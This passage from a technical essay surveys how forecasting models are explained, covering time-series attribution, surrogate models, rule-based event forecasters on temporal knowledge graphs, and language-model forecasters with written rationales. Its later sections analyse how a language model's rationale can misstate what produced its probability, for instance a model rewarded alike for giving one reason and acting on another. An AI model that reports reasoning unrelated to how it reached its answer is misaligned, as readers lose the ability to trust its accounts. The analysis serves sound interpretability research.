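A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have produced a different output, and usually the smallest such change. Suppose the town's substation can carry 115 megawatts. In the company's model, making the hot holiday a working day lowers the forecast to 112, which is within capacity. In the additive model, the same change lowers it only to 118.5. The counterfactual distinguishes two models that have identical Shapley values, but other changes may also work (mild weather would be enough in both). A counterfactual also shows only how the model's output would change. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom can lower a model's estimate of a disease without affecting the disease.

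### What time series add

Many forecasting models take a long stretch of past values as input, and each value counts as a feature. Neighbouring values are usually similar. Yesterday's demand, for example, carries much of the same information as the previous day's, so a model may be about equally accurate whichever it uses.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one trained model relies mainly on yesterday's demand and an equally accurate one relies mainly on the previous day's. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so a stable ranking is wrong about one of them. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two days unranked, which makes it incomplete.

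*Signal or noise?* measured this instability in networks that classify heart recordings. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map could still be faithful, since the networks may differ internally. But a company that retrains its model every month shouldn't expect last month's explanation to hold. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for simple functions, and recommends scoring groups of features together. For a demand series, that could mean scoring whole weeks instead of days.

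Changing one value at a time also produces series that would never occur. If demand is around 120 all afternoon and the method replaces the 3 p.m. value with the yearly average of 80, the model receives a series with a one-hour drop unlike anything in its training data. Its response to that drop may have little to do with how it handles a normal afternoon.

A forecasting model returns a value for every future step, and each value may depend on different parts of the past. Yesterday's demand may matter a lot for tomorrow's forecast but little for next Thursday's. Kreuzer and colleagues criticise ShapTime, a Shapley method for time series, because it scores only the effect on the mean of the whole forecast. ShapTime is also slow because it tries every subset of the input segments. Scoring 20 time steps separately takes 2²⁰ runs, or more than a million.

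### More realistic changes to the past

PAX-TS, proposed by Kreuzer and colleagues, spreads each change over neighbouring steps. With their settings, a 10% increase in one day's value also raises the days next to it by up to 7.8% and the days beyond those by up to 3.7%. The method tries six changes at each step, from −10% to +10%, and divides the change in the forecast by the change in the input. For 20 past and 20 future steps, this takes about 120 runs and produces a 20 × 20 table of how much each past step raises or lowers the forecast for each future step.

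The method was applied to six forecasting models and a naive benchmark on ten datasets. On monthly rainfall, SegRNN forecast poorly, and its table showed that it relied almost entirely on the most recent month of input. The table for the most accurate model, MultiPatchFormer, had diagonal stripes that matched the yearly cycle. Across all the datasets, models that relied on the most recent time step had an average error of 0.96 times the naive benchmark's, compared with 0.42 times for models whose tables had clear diagonals.

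Kreuzer and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the tables capture how the models behave. They don't report a faithfulness score, and forecast error can't replace one, because a model that forecasts badly can still have a perfectly faithful explanation. A better reason to trust the tables is that every entry is a measured response of the model. However, PAX-TS makes small changes around one step at a time, so it would miss most interactions like the one between heat and holidays.

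Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, train a second network to produce realistic inputs. Its encoder translates a series into a long list of "concepts", most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the series from that list. Training pushes the rebuilt series to resemble the original and to get the same output from the black box. To test an explanation, the researchers switch off the concepts that it marks as relevant, rebuild the series and run the black box again. Their faithfulness score is the squared change in the output:

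F = ‖f(original series) − f(series rebuilt without the relevant concepts)‖²

On two energy datasets, TimeSAE scored 2.12 and 2.09. The best rival method on each scored 1.90 and 1.70, and integrated gradients scored 1.00 and 0.95. The method CounTS did slightly better than TimeSAE on heart recordings (1.86 against 1.78) and on movement data from long jumpers (1.89 against 1.86).

A high score shows that the removed concepts had a large effect on the output. But the score doesn't penalise a method for removing more than it needs to, so an explanation that marked everything as relevant could score very well. The formula also compares the original series with a rebuilt one, so a poor reconstruction can raise the score even if the explanation is bad. Because the network finds the concepts itself, someone still has to match them to the terms engineers use.

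### A separate explanation for each future step

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) measures how much the model's internal vector changes each time the window of past data moves forward by one step, a quantity termed semantic flow. For each future step, it converts these measurements into weights on past steps. The method therefore needs access to the internal vectors or a stable substitute, which the owner of a secret model may not provide.

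They tested it on MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model, with forecasts of 72 steps. They replaced the past values that an explanation ranked highest with the dataset's mean and measured the change in the forecast. A future step passed if the change exceeded a minimum size and was also sufficiently larger than the change from replacing randomly chosen and low-ranked values. The percentage of future steps that passed was:

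| Method | Industrial monitoring | Exchange rates | Illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP (Shapley values for sequences) | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| Semantic flow with local surrogates | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |

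Semantic flow came first or tied for first on three datasets. The local surrogates in the last row, which are linear models much like LIME's, are meant to make the explanation easier to read, but they lowered the pass rate on every dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that a linear surrogate approximates a strongly nonlinear model poorly, and they recommend using one only where it fits well.

The control replacements make this a stricter test than TimeSAE's score. But replacing values with the dataset's mean creates the kind of artificial series that the method's designers wanted to avoid.

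The explanations for different future steps also differ less than they appear to. The semantic flow at a given point in the past is the same for every future step, and only its weight changes. The designers set that weight with a fixed formula, exp(−age/s), and make s larger for more distant steps. If s is 5 for tomorrow and 20 for next month, a change ten steps ago has a weight of 0.14 in tomorrow's explanation and 0.61 in next month's, whatever model is being explained. The explanations therefore can't show whether MOMENT itself uses older data for longer forecasts.

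### Explaining an imitation of the model

A surrogate can also approximate a model over its whole range. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, do this for AutoGluon, which combines statistical models, neural networks and pretrained models. They first shuffled AutoGluon's inputs to see which ones mattered, but the results were unstable. They then trained LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees, to reproduce AutoGluon's forecasts for 70 series of daily Walmart sales. SHAP values are quick to compute for trees, and Zhao and Ma offer the surrogate's SHAP values as an explanation of AutoGluon's forecasts.

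To test faithfulness, Zhao and Ma added an artificial price with a known effect on sales, retrained the surrogate and computed SHAP values for the price. The correlation between those values and the known effect was 0.961. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover a simple effect the surrogate has learned, but it doesn't show that the surrogate and AutoGluon use the same information. Zhao and Ma gave the surrogate its own inputs, such as rolling averages and the month, because these are easy to interpret. The surrogate could therefore reproduce AutoGluon's forecasts in a different way. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS.

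The surrogate also imitates AutoGluon less well when sales are erratic. Zhao and Ma therefore score each series for predictability and suggest flagging those that look no more predictable than noise. Of the 70 series in their experiment, each covering a whole department of a store, 66 passed this check, compared with only 496 of 3,049 individual products.

If the surrogate and AutoGluon disagree, the base value and the SHAP values add up to the surrogate's forecast instead of AutoGluon's. Suppose the base value is 100, the surrogate forecasts 110 and AutoGluon forecasts 120. Zhao and Ma describe an optional fix that would double every SHAP value so that the total comes to 120. They admit that the fix has no theoretical support. It would also remove the gap between the total and AutoGluon's forecast, which is the most visible sign that the explanation doesn't fit the model.

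### Explanations that disagree

For the peaked model at 30°C, SHAP gives temperature a score of +20, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of −2. Both are correct, because SHAP compares today with a day at 20°C and LIME compares it with slightly warmer or cooler days. A reader who sees only the opposite signs will think that one of the numbers must be wrong.

According to Haufe and colleagues, different methods often give inconsistent explanations, and a company that has to justify a decision can exploit this by choosing the explanation that suits it. Krishna and co-authors called this inconsistency the disagreement problem. Tests of faithfulness don't settle which method to believe, because different tests rank the methods differently. The ranking on a single test can also change from one dataset to another. For MOMENT, TimeSHAP beat integrated gradients on the industrial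 data (99.1% to 83.8%) but lost to it on the illness data (44.4% to 76.1%).

*Metabolic Saliency as KL-Divergence Estimator* cites work by Slack and co-authors showing that people can also manipulate SHAP and LIME into giving misleading explanations without changing the model's predictions.

### Finding an input that should not matter

Attributions are most useful for raising suspicions that someone can then check. Suppose a model of pump failure gives a high score to the number of spare parts on order. An engineer may realise that staff order parts after a pump has started to fail, so the forecast depends partly on staff having already noticed the problem. She can check this in an afternoon by changing the number and running the model again, or by retraining the model without that input.

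A low score is much weaker evidence that an input doesn't matter, since opposite effects can cancel, as they did for the holiday. A company therefore can't use a SHAP value of zero to prove that its model doesn't use someone's race.

Interpreting high scores also requires knowing where the data come from. Suppose a sensor's reading is the heat from a worn bearing plus the temperature of the room. Room temperature has nothing to do with failure, but a good model will subtract it from the reading to isolate the heat from the bearing. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor, and they report that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. These scores are faithful, because the model does use the room temperature. But an engineer who thought the score was a mistake and removed the input would make the forecasts worse. Testing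 the model by removing inputs wouldn't prevent this, because it would only confirm that the room temperature affects the output.

A user with a specific question about the model may not need attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for the question can work better than many complicated attribution methods. For example, a grid operator worried about a slightly hotter day can enter 31°C and see whether the forecast is 122 or 118.

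## Event forecasts derived from explicit rules

A forecaster built from explicit rules makes a prediction by checking whether certain conditions hold, and its explanation is the list of conditions that held. It therefore avoids a problem with attributions, which can misrepresent a model because a separate procedure produces them. Researchers have developed such forecasters mainly for political events and other facts that fit into a short record.

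### Forecasting from a list of dated facts

A temporal knowledge graph is a list of facts that each have a subject, a relation, an object and a date. It is called a graph because the subjects and objects, known as entities, can be drawn as points and the facts as labelled arrows between them. ICEWS14, a widely used dataset of political events from 2014, includes the fact (Angela Merkel, discuss by telephone, Barack Obama, 22 July 2014). It has 7,128 entities, such as people and countries, and 230 relations.

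Researchers test a forecasting method by hiding one name in a later fact, as in (Angela Merkel, consult, ?, 9 August 2014). The method uses earlier facts to rank all the entities as possible answers, and the researchers check how high it ranks the hidden name, here Barack Obama. The question already includes the information that Merkel consulted somebody that day.

### How TLogic learns its rules

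*TLogic* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that finds rules by walking backward in time through the graph. Suppose the training data include the fact that leader A consulted leader B on 10 March. TLogic starts from this fact, moves to B, and picks an earlier fact that connects B to A, for example that A telephoned B on 2 March. It is more likely to pick recent facts, with one from the day before about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one from two days before.

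TLogic then replaces the names and dates with variables, which turns the walk into a rule:

(X, consult, Y, later date) ← (X, discuss by telephone, Y, earlier date)

The condition is to the right of the arrow, and the conclusion is to the left. Conditions can contain up to three facts and involve other entities. One learned rule is that if X gives military aid to Y, and Z then declares an intention to protect Y, X will later give military aid to Z.

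Most rules have exceptions, so TLogic computes a confidence for each one. It samples 500 cases from the training data in which the condition held and counts how often the conclusion followed:

confidence = cases in which the conclusion followed / cases in which the condition held

The telephone rule has a confidence of 0.57, so a consultation followed in 57% of the sampled cases. The rule about military aid has a confidence of 0.75.

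### From rules to a ranking

To answer the question about Merkel, TLogic looks for earlier facts that satisfy the conditions of its rules about consulting. Each match points to a candidate. The score that a rule gives a candidate depends on the rule's confidence and on how recent the match is:

score = a × confidence + (1 − a) × exp(−λ × days since the earliest fact in the match)

If a rule matches in several ways, TLogic uses the match whose earliest fact is most recent. The best settings on ICEWS14 were a = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues show two matches that lead to Obama:

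- Merkel and Obama spoke by telephone on 22 July, 18 days before the date in question. The rule's confidence is 0.57, so the score is 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × exp(−1.8) = 0.37.
- Merkel expressed an intention to meet Obama on 2 May, consulted him on 18 July, and he consulted her on 29 July. The rule's confidence is 0.50, but the earliest fact is 99 days old, so the recency part is almost zero and the score is 0.25.

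TLogic combines the scores for each candidate with a formula called noisy-OR:

combined score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

If two rules gave Obama scores of 0.4 and 0.3, his combined score would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and he would rank above a candidate with a single score of 0.5. The two matches above give 1 − 0.63 × 0.75 = 0.53.

A reader can redo this calculation and change it. If the telephone call were removed and no other call matched, Obama's score from these two rules would fall from 0.53 to 0.25.

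TLogic applies its rules in order of confidence and stops once it has enough candidates (20 in the best setting), so the list of matches can omit lower-confidence rules that fit the case but didn't affect the score. For about 3% of the ICEWS14 questions, no rule matches, and TLogic instead uses how often each entity appears with the relation in the training data.

### Why 0.58 is not a 58% chance

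Liu and colleagues intend the combined score as a probability, but there are several reasons not to read it as one.

Noisy-OR treats the rules as independent, but they often overlap. If the rules that gave Obama 0.4 and 0.3 both rest on the same telephone call, the second adds little evidence, yet it raises his score from 0.4 to 0.58. Even an exact copy of the first rule would raise the score to 0.64.

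The recency part of the score isn't a probability. A rule that is right 1% of the time still gives a score of 0.46 if its condition was met yesterday. The confidence counts a consultation on any later date in the training data, whereas the question is about 9 August. The score also can't express the chance that Merkel will consult nobody, because the question rules that out. Someone who wants to know whether a central bank will cut rates by 31 March needs the chance that it won't.

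Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *CountTRuCoLa*, measured how far such scores can be off, using a rule-based method of their own. Each of its rules has at most one condition, and most have a confidence that depends on the time since the condition last held. If d is the number of time steps since then, the main part of the confidence is

α / (1 + φ) × (2^(−λ(d − 1)) + φ)

The method fits α, λ and φ separately for each rule. With α = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.25, the value is 0.4 after one day and 0.24 after three, and it levels off at 0.08. A second term adjusts this value for how often the condition held recently.

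This makes each confidence an estimate for a particular day, which removes two of the problems with TLogic's scores but not the overlap between rules. On ICEWS14, the average score of the top-ranked candidate and the share of questions it answered correctly were:

| Rules combined | Average top score (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring rule only | 27.1 | 32.9 |
| Top 10 | 51.3 | 35.6 |
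| Top 10, with shrinking weights | 42.2 | 35.9 |
| Top 100 | 56.6 | 34.0 |

With shrinking weights, the second-best rule's score counts at 80%, the third's at 64%, and so on. The scores 0.4 and 0.3 would then combine to 1 − 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.54. This reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Inflated scores hardly affect the ranking, which depends only on their order, but anyone who wants probabilities has to recalibrate the scores against past outcomes.

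### xERTE: a visible graph with learned weights

*Explainable Subgraph Reasoning for Forecasting on Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead presents a model, xERTE, that returns a small part of the graph as its explanation. In one example, xERTE forecasts whom the diplomat Catherine Ashton will visit on 9 November 2014. It starts from Ashton and adds entities that earlier facts connect to her, then entities connected to those. At each step it gives every connection an attention weight and discards those that contribute least. Its answer is the entity with the highest total score, in this case Oman. The connection that contributed most was Ashton's stated intention, dated 4 November, to meet or negotiate with Oman.

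Part of this explanation is exact, because scores travel along the connections by simple arithmetic. If an entity has a score of 0.5 and a connection from it has a weight of 0.6, the connection passes on 0.3. A reader can therefore see which connections gave Oman its score.

A neural network computes the weights from learned vectors for the entities and relations, and these vectors reflect patterns across the whole training set. Oman's connection may therefore have a large weight partly because of past events that are not in the displayed graph. The graph also can't show what would happen without the stated intention of 4 November, because removing it would change other weights. Anyone can check TLogic's 0.57 by counting in the data, but a weight of 0.57 in xERTE is open to the same questions as the attention weights in text classifiers.

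Han and colleagues tested their explanations on 53 people. For each of seven questions, participants saw the correct answer and four pieces of evidence, two with high contribution scores and two with low ones, and judged how relevant each piece was. Their judgements matched the model's order 70.5% of the time on average, and the majority judgement matched it on 18 of 21 items. This is good evidence that people find the explanations plausible, but not that the explanations are faithful to how the model reached its answers.

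### How accurate the rules are

Gastinger and colleagues compared CountTRuCoLa with 11 other methods and two simple baselines on nine datasets. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 for ranking the correct answer first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, and averages over all questions. Multiplied by 100, some of the results were:

| Method | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | POLECAT | YAGO | smallpedia |
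|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLogic (rules) | 42.5 | 29.6 | 22.8 | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| CountTRuCoLa (rules) | 45.0 | 32.8 | 25.6 | 90.9 | 64.4 |
| Recurrency baseline | 37.4 | 28.7 | 19.8 | 90.9 | 60.5 |
| xERTE (learned attention) | 40.9 | 29.2 | – | 87.3 | – |
| RE-GCN (neural) | 42.1 | 32.6 | 17.5 | 82.2 | 59.4 |
| CognTKE (neural, with paths) | 46.1 | 35.2 | 28.7 | 90.6 | 53.4 |

The first three datasets in the table contain political events, and the other two contain general facts from YAGO and Wikidata. CountTRuCoLa had or tied for the best score on four of the nine datasets. CognTKE, which uses attention to weigh chains of up to four facts, beat it by 1.1 to 3.1 points on those three political datasets. But CognTKE ran out of memory on the three largest datasets, while CountTRuCoLa completed all nine without a graphics processor.

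These figures support Rudin's view that a readable model need not be much less accurate. But CountTRuCoLa's designers ran the comparison themselves, and they could not reproduce every rival's published results. In their tests, the neural method DiMNet scored 41.4 on ICEWS14, but its developers had reported 45.7, which would have put it ahead of CountTRuCoLa. They also left out 20 earlier methods, including several based on language models, because of missing code or incompatible tests. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026), which used TLogic to generate plausible future facts for testing language models, cites earlier work that found it hard to name one forecasting system as the best for all situations.

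The datasets may also favour simple rules. The recurrency baseline predicts only that facts will repeat, based on how recently and how often they have occurred, yet it equalled CountTRuCoLa on YAGO and beat every other method on GDELT, a dataset of events from world news. In YAGO, smallpedia and another set of Wikidata facts, more than 85% of the facts directly repeat from one year to the next. Political events repeat less, and on ICEWS14 CountTRuCoLa scored 35.6 with only its repetition rules and 45.0 with all its rules.

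Rules without names can also apply to people missing from the training data. Donald Trump, for example, appears in ICEWS18 but not in ICEWS14. Liu and colleagues tested TLogic on the 2018 questions, and it scored 29.2 with rules learned from the 2014 data and 29.8 with rules learned from the 2018 data, so some of the regularities evidently lasted for years.

### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write rules that would otherwise come from random walks. *Large Language Models-guided Dynamic Adaptation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2024) presents *LLM-DA*, in which a language model proposes general rules and the system computes their confidence on current data. The system also extracts rules from those data with random walks, and the language model uses the extracted rules to revise its low-confidence ones.

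*Denoising the Future* (2026) lists two newer systems of this kind. In CRI, a generator proposes rules and a critic checks them against known facts before the system uses them. TV-LLM estimates how valid the language model's rules are and combines them with separate, graph-based scores for the candidates.

Whether a rule faithfully explains a forecast does not depend on where the rule came from. If the system calculates a candidate's score from the rules and their counted confidences, the explanation is exact even if nobody knows why the language model generated those rules. If a separate opaque component also contributes to the score, the rules explain only their part of it. If a language model takes the past events as input and produces the answer itself, as in some of the other systems on the list, a reader can no longer derive the answer by applying rules.

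### What has followed what

TLogic calculates its forecasts from the same reasons that explain them. For example, one reason to expect a consultation after a telephone call is that consultations followed 57% of calls, and TLogic uses that percentage in its calculation. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction, and the relations have names that a diplomat would understand.

A faithful explanation can still be hard to use. TLogic learned more than 19,000 rules from ICEWS14, which is too many to read, so a reader has to rely on the few that apply to a given case. Gastinger and colleagues note that they have not tested whether people understand CountTRuCoLa's explanations.

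TLogic's rules also don't show why one event follows another, because TLogic only counts sequences of events. A crisis might lead two leaders to telephone each other and then to meet, and the data would support the telephone rule even if the calls had no effect on the meetings. In that case, an aide who arranged a call to bring about a meeting would be misusing the rule. Language-model agents, by contrast, can write graphs of supposed causes.

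Sometimes a rule describes a sequence of news reports rather than events. GDELT collects events from the world's media every 15 minutes, and Gastinger and colleagues attribute some of its short-term repetition to media coverage. A rule that one government's criticism of another will recur within the hour may have high confidence because newspapers repeat the story. The rule would correctly explain the model's forecast, but a diplomat would be wrong to take it as a sign of worsening relations.

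## How language models produce a probability and a written rationale

A language model works from ordinary text, so it can attempt questions about things that nobody has recorded as dated facts. Rules learned from dated facts can't answer those questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of FutureSearch's commercial system on how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system returned a 7% chance, four reasons and 212 cited sources after five minutes, at a cost of $8.

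The reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project to end them has little time for trials and approval, that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and that the United States doesn't routinely count colds. The system presented these as obstacles that would all have to be overcome, but it gave no probabilities that could be multiplied to produce the forecast. A reader could accept all four reasons and still not know why the answer was 7% instead of 3% or 15%.

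### From a question to a probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early system of this kind, and later ones still follow much of its design. It answers yes-or-no questions from forecasting websites, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 2023. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes search queries. It also splits the question into smaller ones, so that a search about an election covers campaign finances and the economy as well as polls.
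2. News services return articles. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low ratings.
3. GPT-3.5 summarises the remaining articles, and the 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model, GPT-4.
4. GPT-4 restates the question, writes arguments for and against, weighs them and gives a first probability. It then checks that figure for overconfidence and against how often similar events have happened, and revises it.
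5. The system collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different instructions and three from a specially trained version. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme values.

Halawi and colleagues tested the system on 914 questions that opened after the models' training data ended. The system could search only for articles published before a simulated forecast date. Its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the websites' users. GPT-4 without articles scored 0.206. Adding articles improved this to 0.186, and using the specially trained version improved it further to 0.179.

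Writing out arguments did little by itself to improve forecasts. Without articles, GPT-4 scored 0.208 with a simple prompt (the instructions a model receives) and 0.209 with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning prompt worsened the score of a smaller model, Llama-2-13B, from 0.226 to 0.268. Newer models seem to gain more from reasoning. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same language model, but one was set to a higher level of reasoning effort, and that bot did better in all eight pairs. This suggests that the extra computation helps, but it doesn't show that the written arguments describe how.

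The prompt also determines much of what a rationale looks like. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus asks its own bots to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no", one that leads to "yes", and finally the probability. It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. The bots' rationales will therefore contain a scenario for each side even if neither affected the probability, and the bots may stress the status quo because they were told to.

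### Training that rewards the number

To produce the specially trained version of GPT-4, Halawi and colleagues had language models write many forecasts for questions whose outcomes were already known. They kept a forecast, with its reasoning, only if its Brier score was better than the crowd's. Suppose the crowd gave 60% and a model wrote an argument for 70%:

- The event happens: the model scores 0.09 and the crowd 0.16, so the argument becomes training material.
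- The event does not happen: the model scores 0.49 and the crowd 0.36, so the argument goes in the bin.

The same argument could therefore be kept for training or rejected, depending on the outcome of the event. Of 73,632 pieces of reasoning, 13,253 passed, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. No step checked whether an argument was sound or whether it had led to the probability, though over many questions sound arguments should pass more often than unsound ones.

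To avoid teaching overconfidence, the researchers also discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. Both steps weakened the connection between the argument and the number. In the example, GPT-4 would learn to write the argument for 70% and follow it with 65%. Halawi and colleagues say that a model's written reasoning lets people partially understand its forecast, but their training procedure gives little support for this, because it taught the model to imitate text in which they had changed the number after the reasoning was written.

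Later systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a small model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles. A sample question from the same procedure, too recent for the training set, asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. OpenForecaster receives up to five passages from older news articles, writes a reasoning trace, and ends with a name and a probability q that the name is right. Its reward is

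- right answer: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong answer: −q²

If the model gives a name with a stated probability of q = 0.3, the reward is 1.51 if the name is right and −0.09 if it is wrong. If the name has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

The extra 1 for a right answer encourages the model to guess on hard questions. Without it, a correct name given with q = 0.05 earns less than 0.1. A model trained without the extra 1 answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% for a model trained with it.

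The reward isn't based on the reasoning trace. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the whole text of any answer with an above-average reward becomes more likely, including the reasoning. Chandak and colleagues chose questions with open answers partly because bad reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, and training then reinforces it. Few wrong arguments lead to the right name on a question like the one about Ukraine, so luck plays a smaller role. But the model would get the same reward if it picked the name for one reason and wrote down another.

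Carelessly written training questions can also teach a model shortcuts. More than 40% of the questions selected from the first drafts contained their own answers, and training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. After training on questions with the leaks removed, OpenForecaster outscored GPT OSS 120B, a model about 15 times its size, on 302 later questions.

The way rewards are calculated in training can also shift the probabilities. A common version of the procedure divides each reward by how much the rewards for that question vary. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasters trained with and without this division. The division made the stated probabilities too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. Chandak and colleagues had left it out of their training. A rationale from the overconfident version would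 contain arguments about Ukrainian politics but no sign that the division had raised the probability.

### A written belief carried from step to step

Halawi and colleagues' system searches first and reasons afterwards. Newer systems often work as agents: the model searches, reads the results, and decides what to look for next. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, presents an agent called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which has to write down its current belief at every step. The belief has a fixed form:

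- a probability
- a confidence level (low, medium or high)
- the main evidence for and against
- open questions to investigate next

If each new belief depended only on the previous one and the latest search result, the written evidence would be more than commentary. Any older finding would have to pass through it to reach the forecast. Whether that is so depends on what the model receives at each step, and Murphy tested two versions:

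- Full version: the instructions and every earlier belief, action and search result.
- Markov version: the instructions, the latest belief and action, and the latest search result.

In the full version, the model can read all the raw results, so if someone deleted a line from the evidence list, the model could still see the article behind it. The written belief is then much like a concept bottleneck with a large side channel, since information can bypass it. The main test of whether a written belief helps used the full version.

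The Markov version removes the older raw results. Murphy compared the two versions on 100 new questions using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the Markov version scored 75.1 and the full version 72.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4, so the Markov version's advantage may be due to chance, but there is no sign that accuracy falls much when older evidence is available only through the written belief.

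In the Markov version, the final number can still depend on things other than the evidence list. The belief includes the previous probability, so the model can carry a figure of 65% from step to step whatever the list contains. The instructions also remain in the model's input, and for questions taken from prediction markets (where people trade on outcomes), they include the market price. Murphy reports that adding the price improves accuracy substantially. To test whether the evidence list affects the forecast, someone would have to edit the list and rerun the next step.

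To test whether writing the belief improves accuracy, Murphy ran the same agent with and without it, using three language models. The change in the Brier Index was:

| Language model | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on market questions was a drop in average Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025. GPT-5.4's losses are small enough to be chance. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ, but he notes that repeated runs agreed much more closely with a written belief for both Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. Ye and colleagues gave their agent a similar notebook to carry from one forecast date to the next and found no benefit. They suspect this is because training never rewarded the agent for writing notes that helped later forecasts.

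"Bayesian" in the agent's name is loose, since the language model simply writes a new probability. Murphy also tried a version that calculates it. For each search result, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The calculation works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and adds

0.35 × ln[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

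for each result. With ratings of 8 and 3, a forecast of 50% would rise to 58%. A reader could check this sum like the shop's sum for a holiday Monday, although the ratings themselves would still come from an opaque model.

The calculation was less accurate than the language model's own probability. On 80 questions, the best variant of the calculation had an average Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.088 when the model wrote the probability itself and 0.136 for the starting probabilities alone. Murphy had also chosen the factor of 0.35 because it worked well on these same questions, so the true gap may be larger. Nobody can read how the model gets from the evidence to a number, although that step produces more accurate forecasts than the calculation does.

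### What the log records and what the rationale claims

An agent leaves two records that readers easily confuse, a log and a rationale. The log shows what the agent did, because the surrounding software saves each search, result and stated probability as it occurs. The model writes the rationale, so any explanation there of what moved the forecast is the model's own claim. Readers can check whether the 212 sources on colds support the four reasons, but the sources can't confirm that those reasons produced the 7%.

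A log can also suggest more than it proves. In Halawi and colleagues' system, GPT-4 received summaries, so a cited article is one that GPT-3.5 had read and condensed. Even when a model has the full text in front of it, the text doesn't determine the forecast. Ye and colleagues showed this by saving the articles that their agent found before and after training and giving them to several models that couldn't search for more:

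| Model that read the articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

These Brier scores add up the squared errors for all possible answers, so they tend to be higher than the yes-or-no scores above. Every model did much worse without the articles. But exchanging one set of articles for the other changed the score by at most 0.016, while training GLM-4.5-Air changed its score with the same articles by about 0.06. Two forecasts can therefore differ considerably even when they cite identical sources.

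In one of Murphy's examples, the log doesn't establish why the agent's forecast changed. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025 (it did not). In one run, the agent's probability rose from 5% to 65% after it read about the president's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico. It stayed at 65% through seven more steps of searching, then fell to 28% when the agent submitted its forecast, with the comment that static sites take one to three years to update. Murphy interprets the fall as the model finally combining two earlier concerns. But the last search, one step earlier, had shown that WorldAtlas uses static map images, so the fall could also be a late response to that result. The log shows when the probability changed and what the model had seen by then, but finding out why it changed takes an experiment that alters the evidence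 or the reasoning.

### When no rationale argues for the final number

The agent's five runs on the WorldAtlas question averaged 57%. Only one run recognised the problem with static maps, and it ended at 28%, so the other four must have averaged 64%. Showing the combined 57% with that run's sceptical rationale would puzzle readers, but showing it with any of the others would leave out the problem with the maps.

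Most systems combine several runs, and many then adjust the result. Suppose three runs give 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. One common method averages their log-odds:

- log-odds of the three runs: 0.20, 0.85 and 1.39
- average: 0.81, which converts back to a probability of 0.69
- average stretched by 1.5: 1.22, which converts back to 0.77

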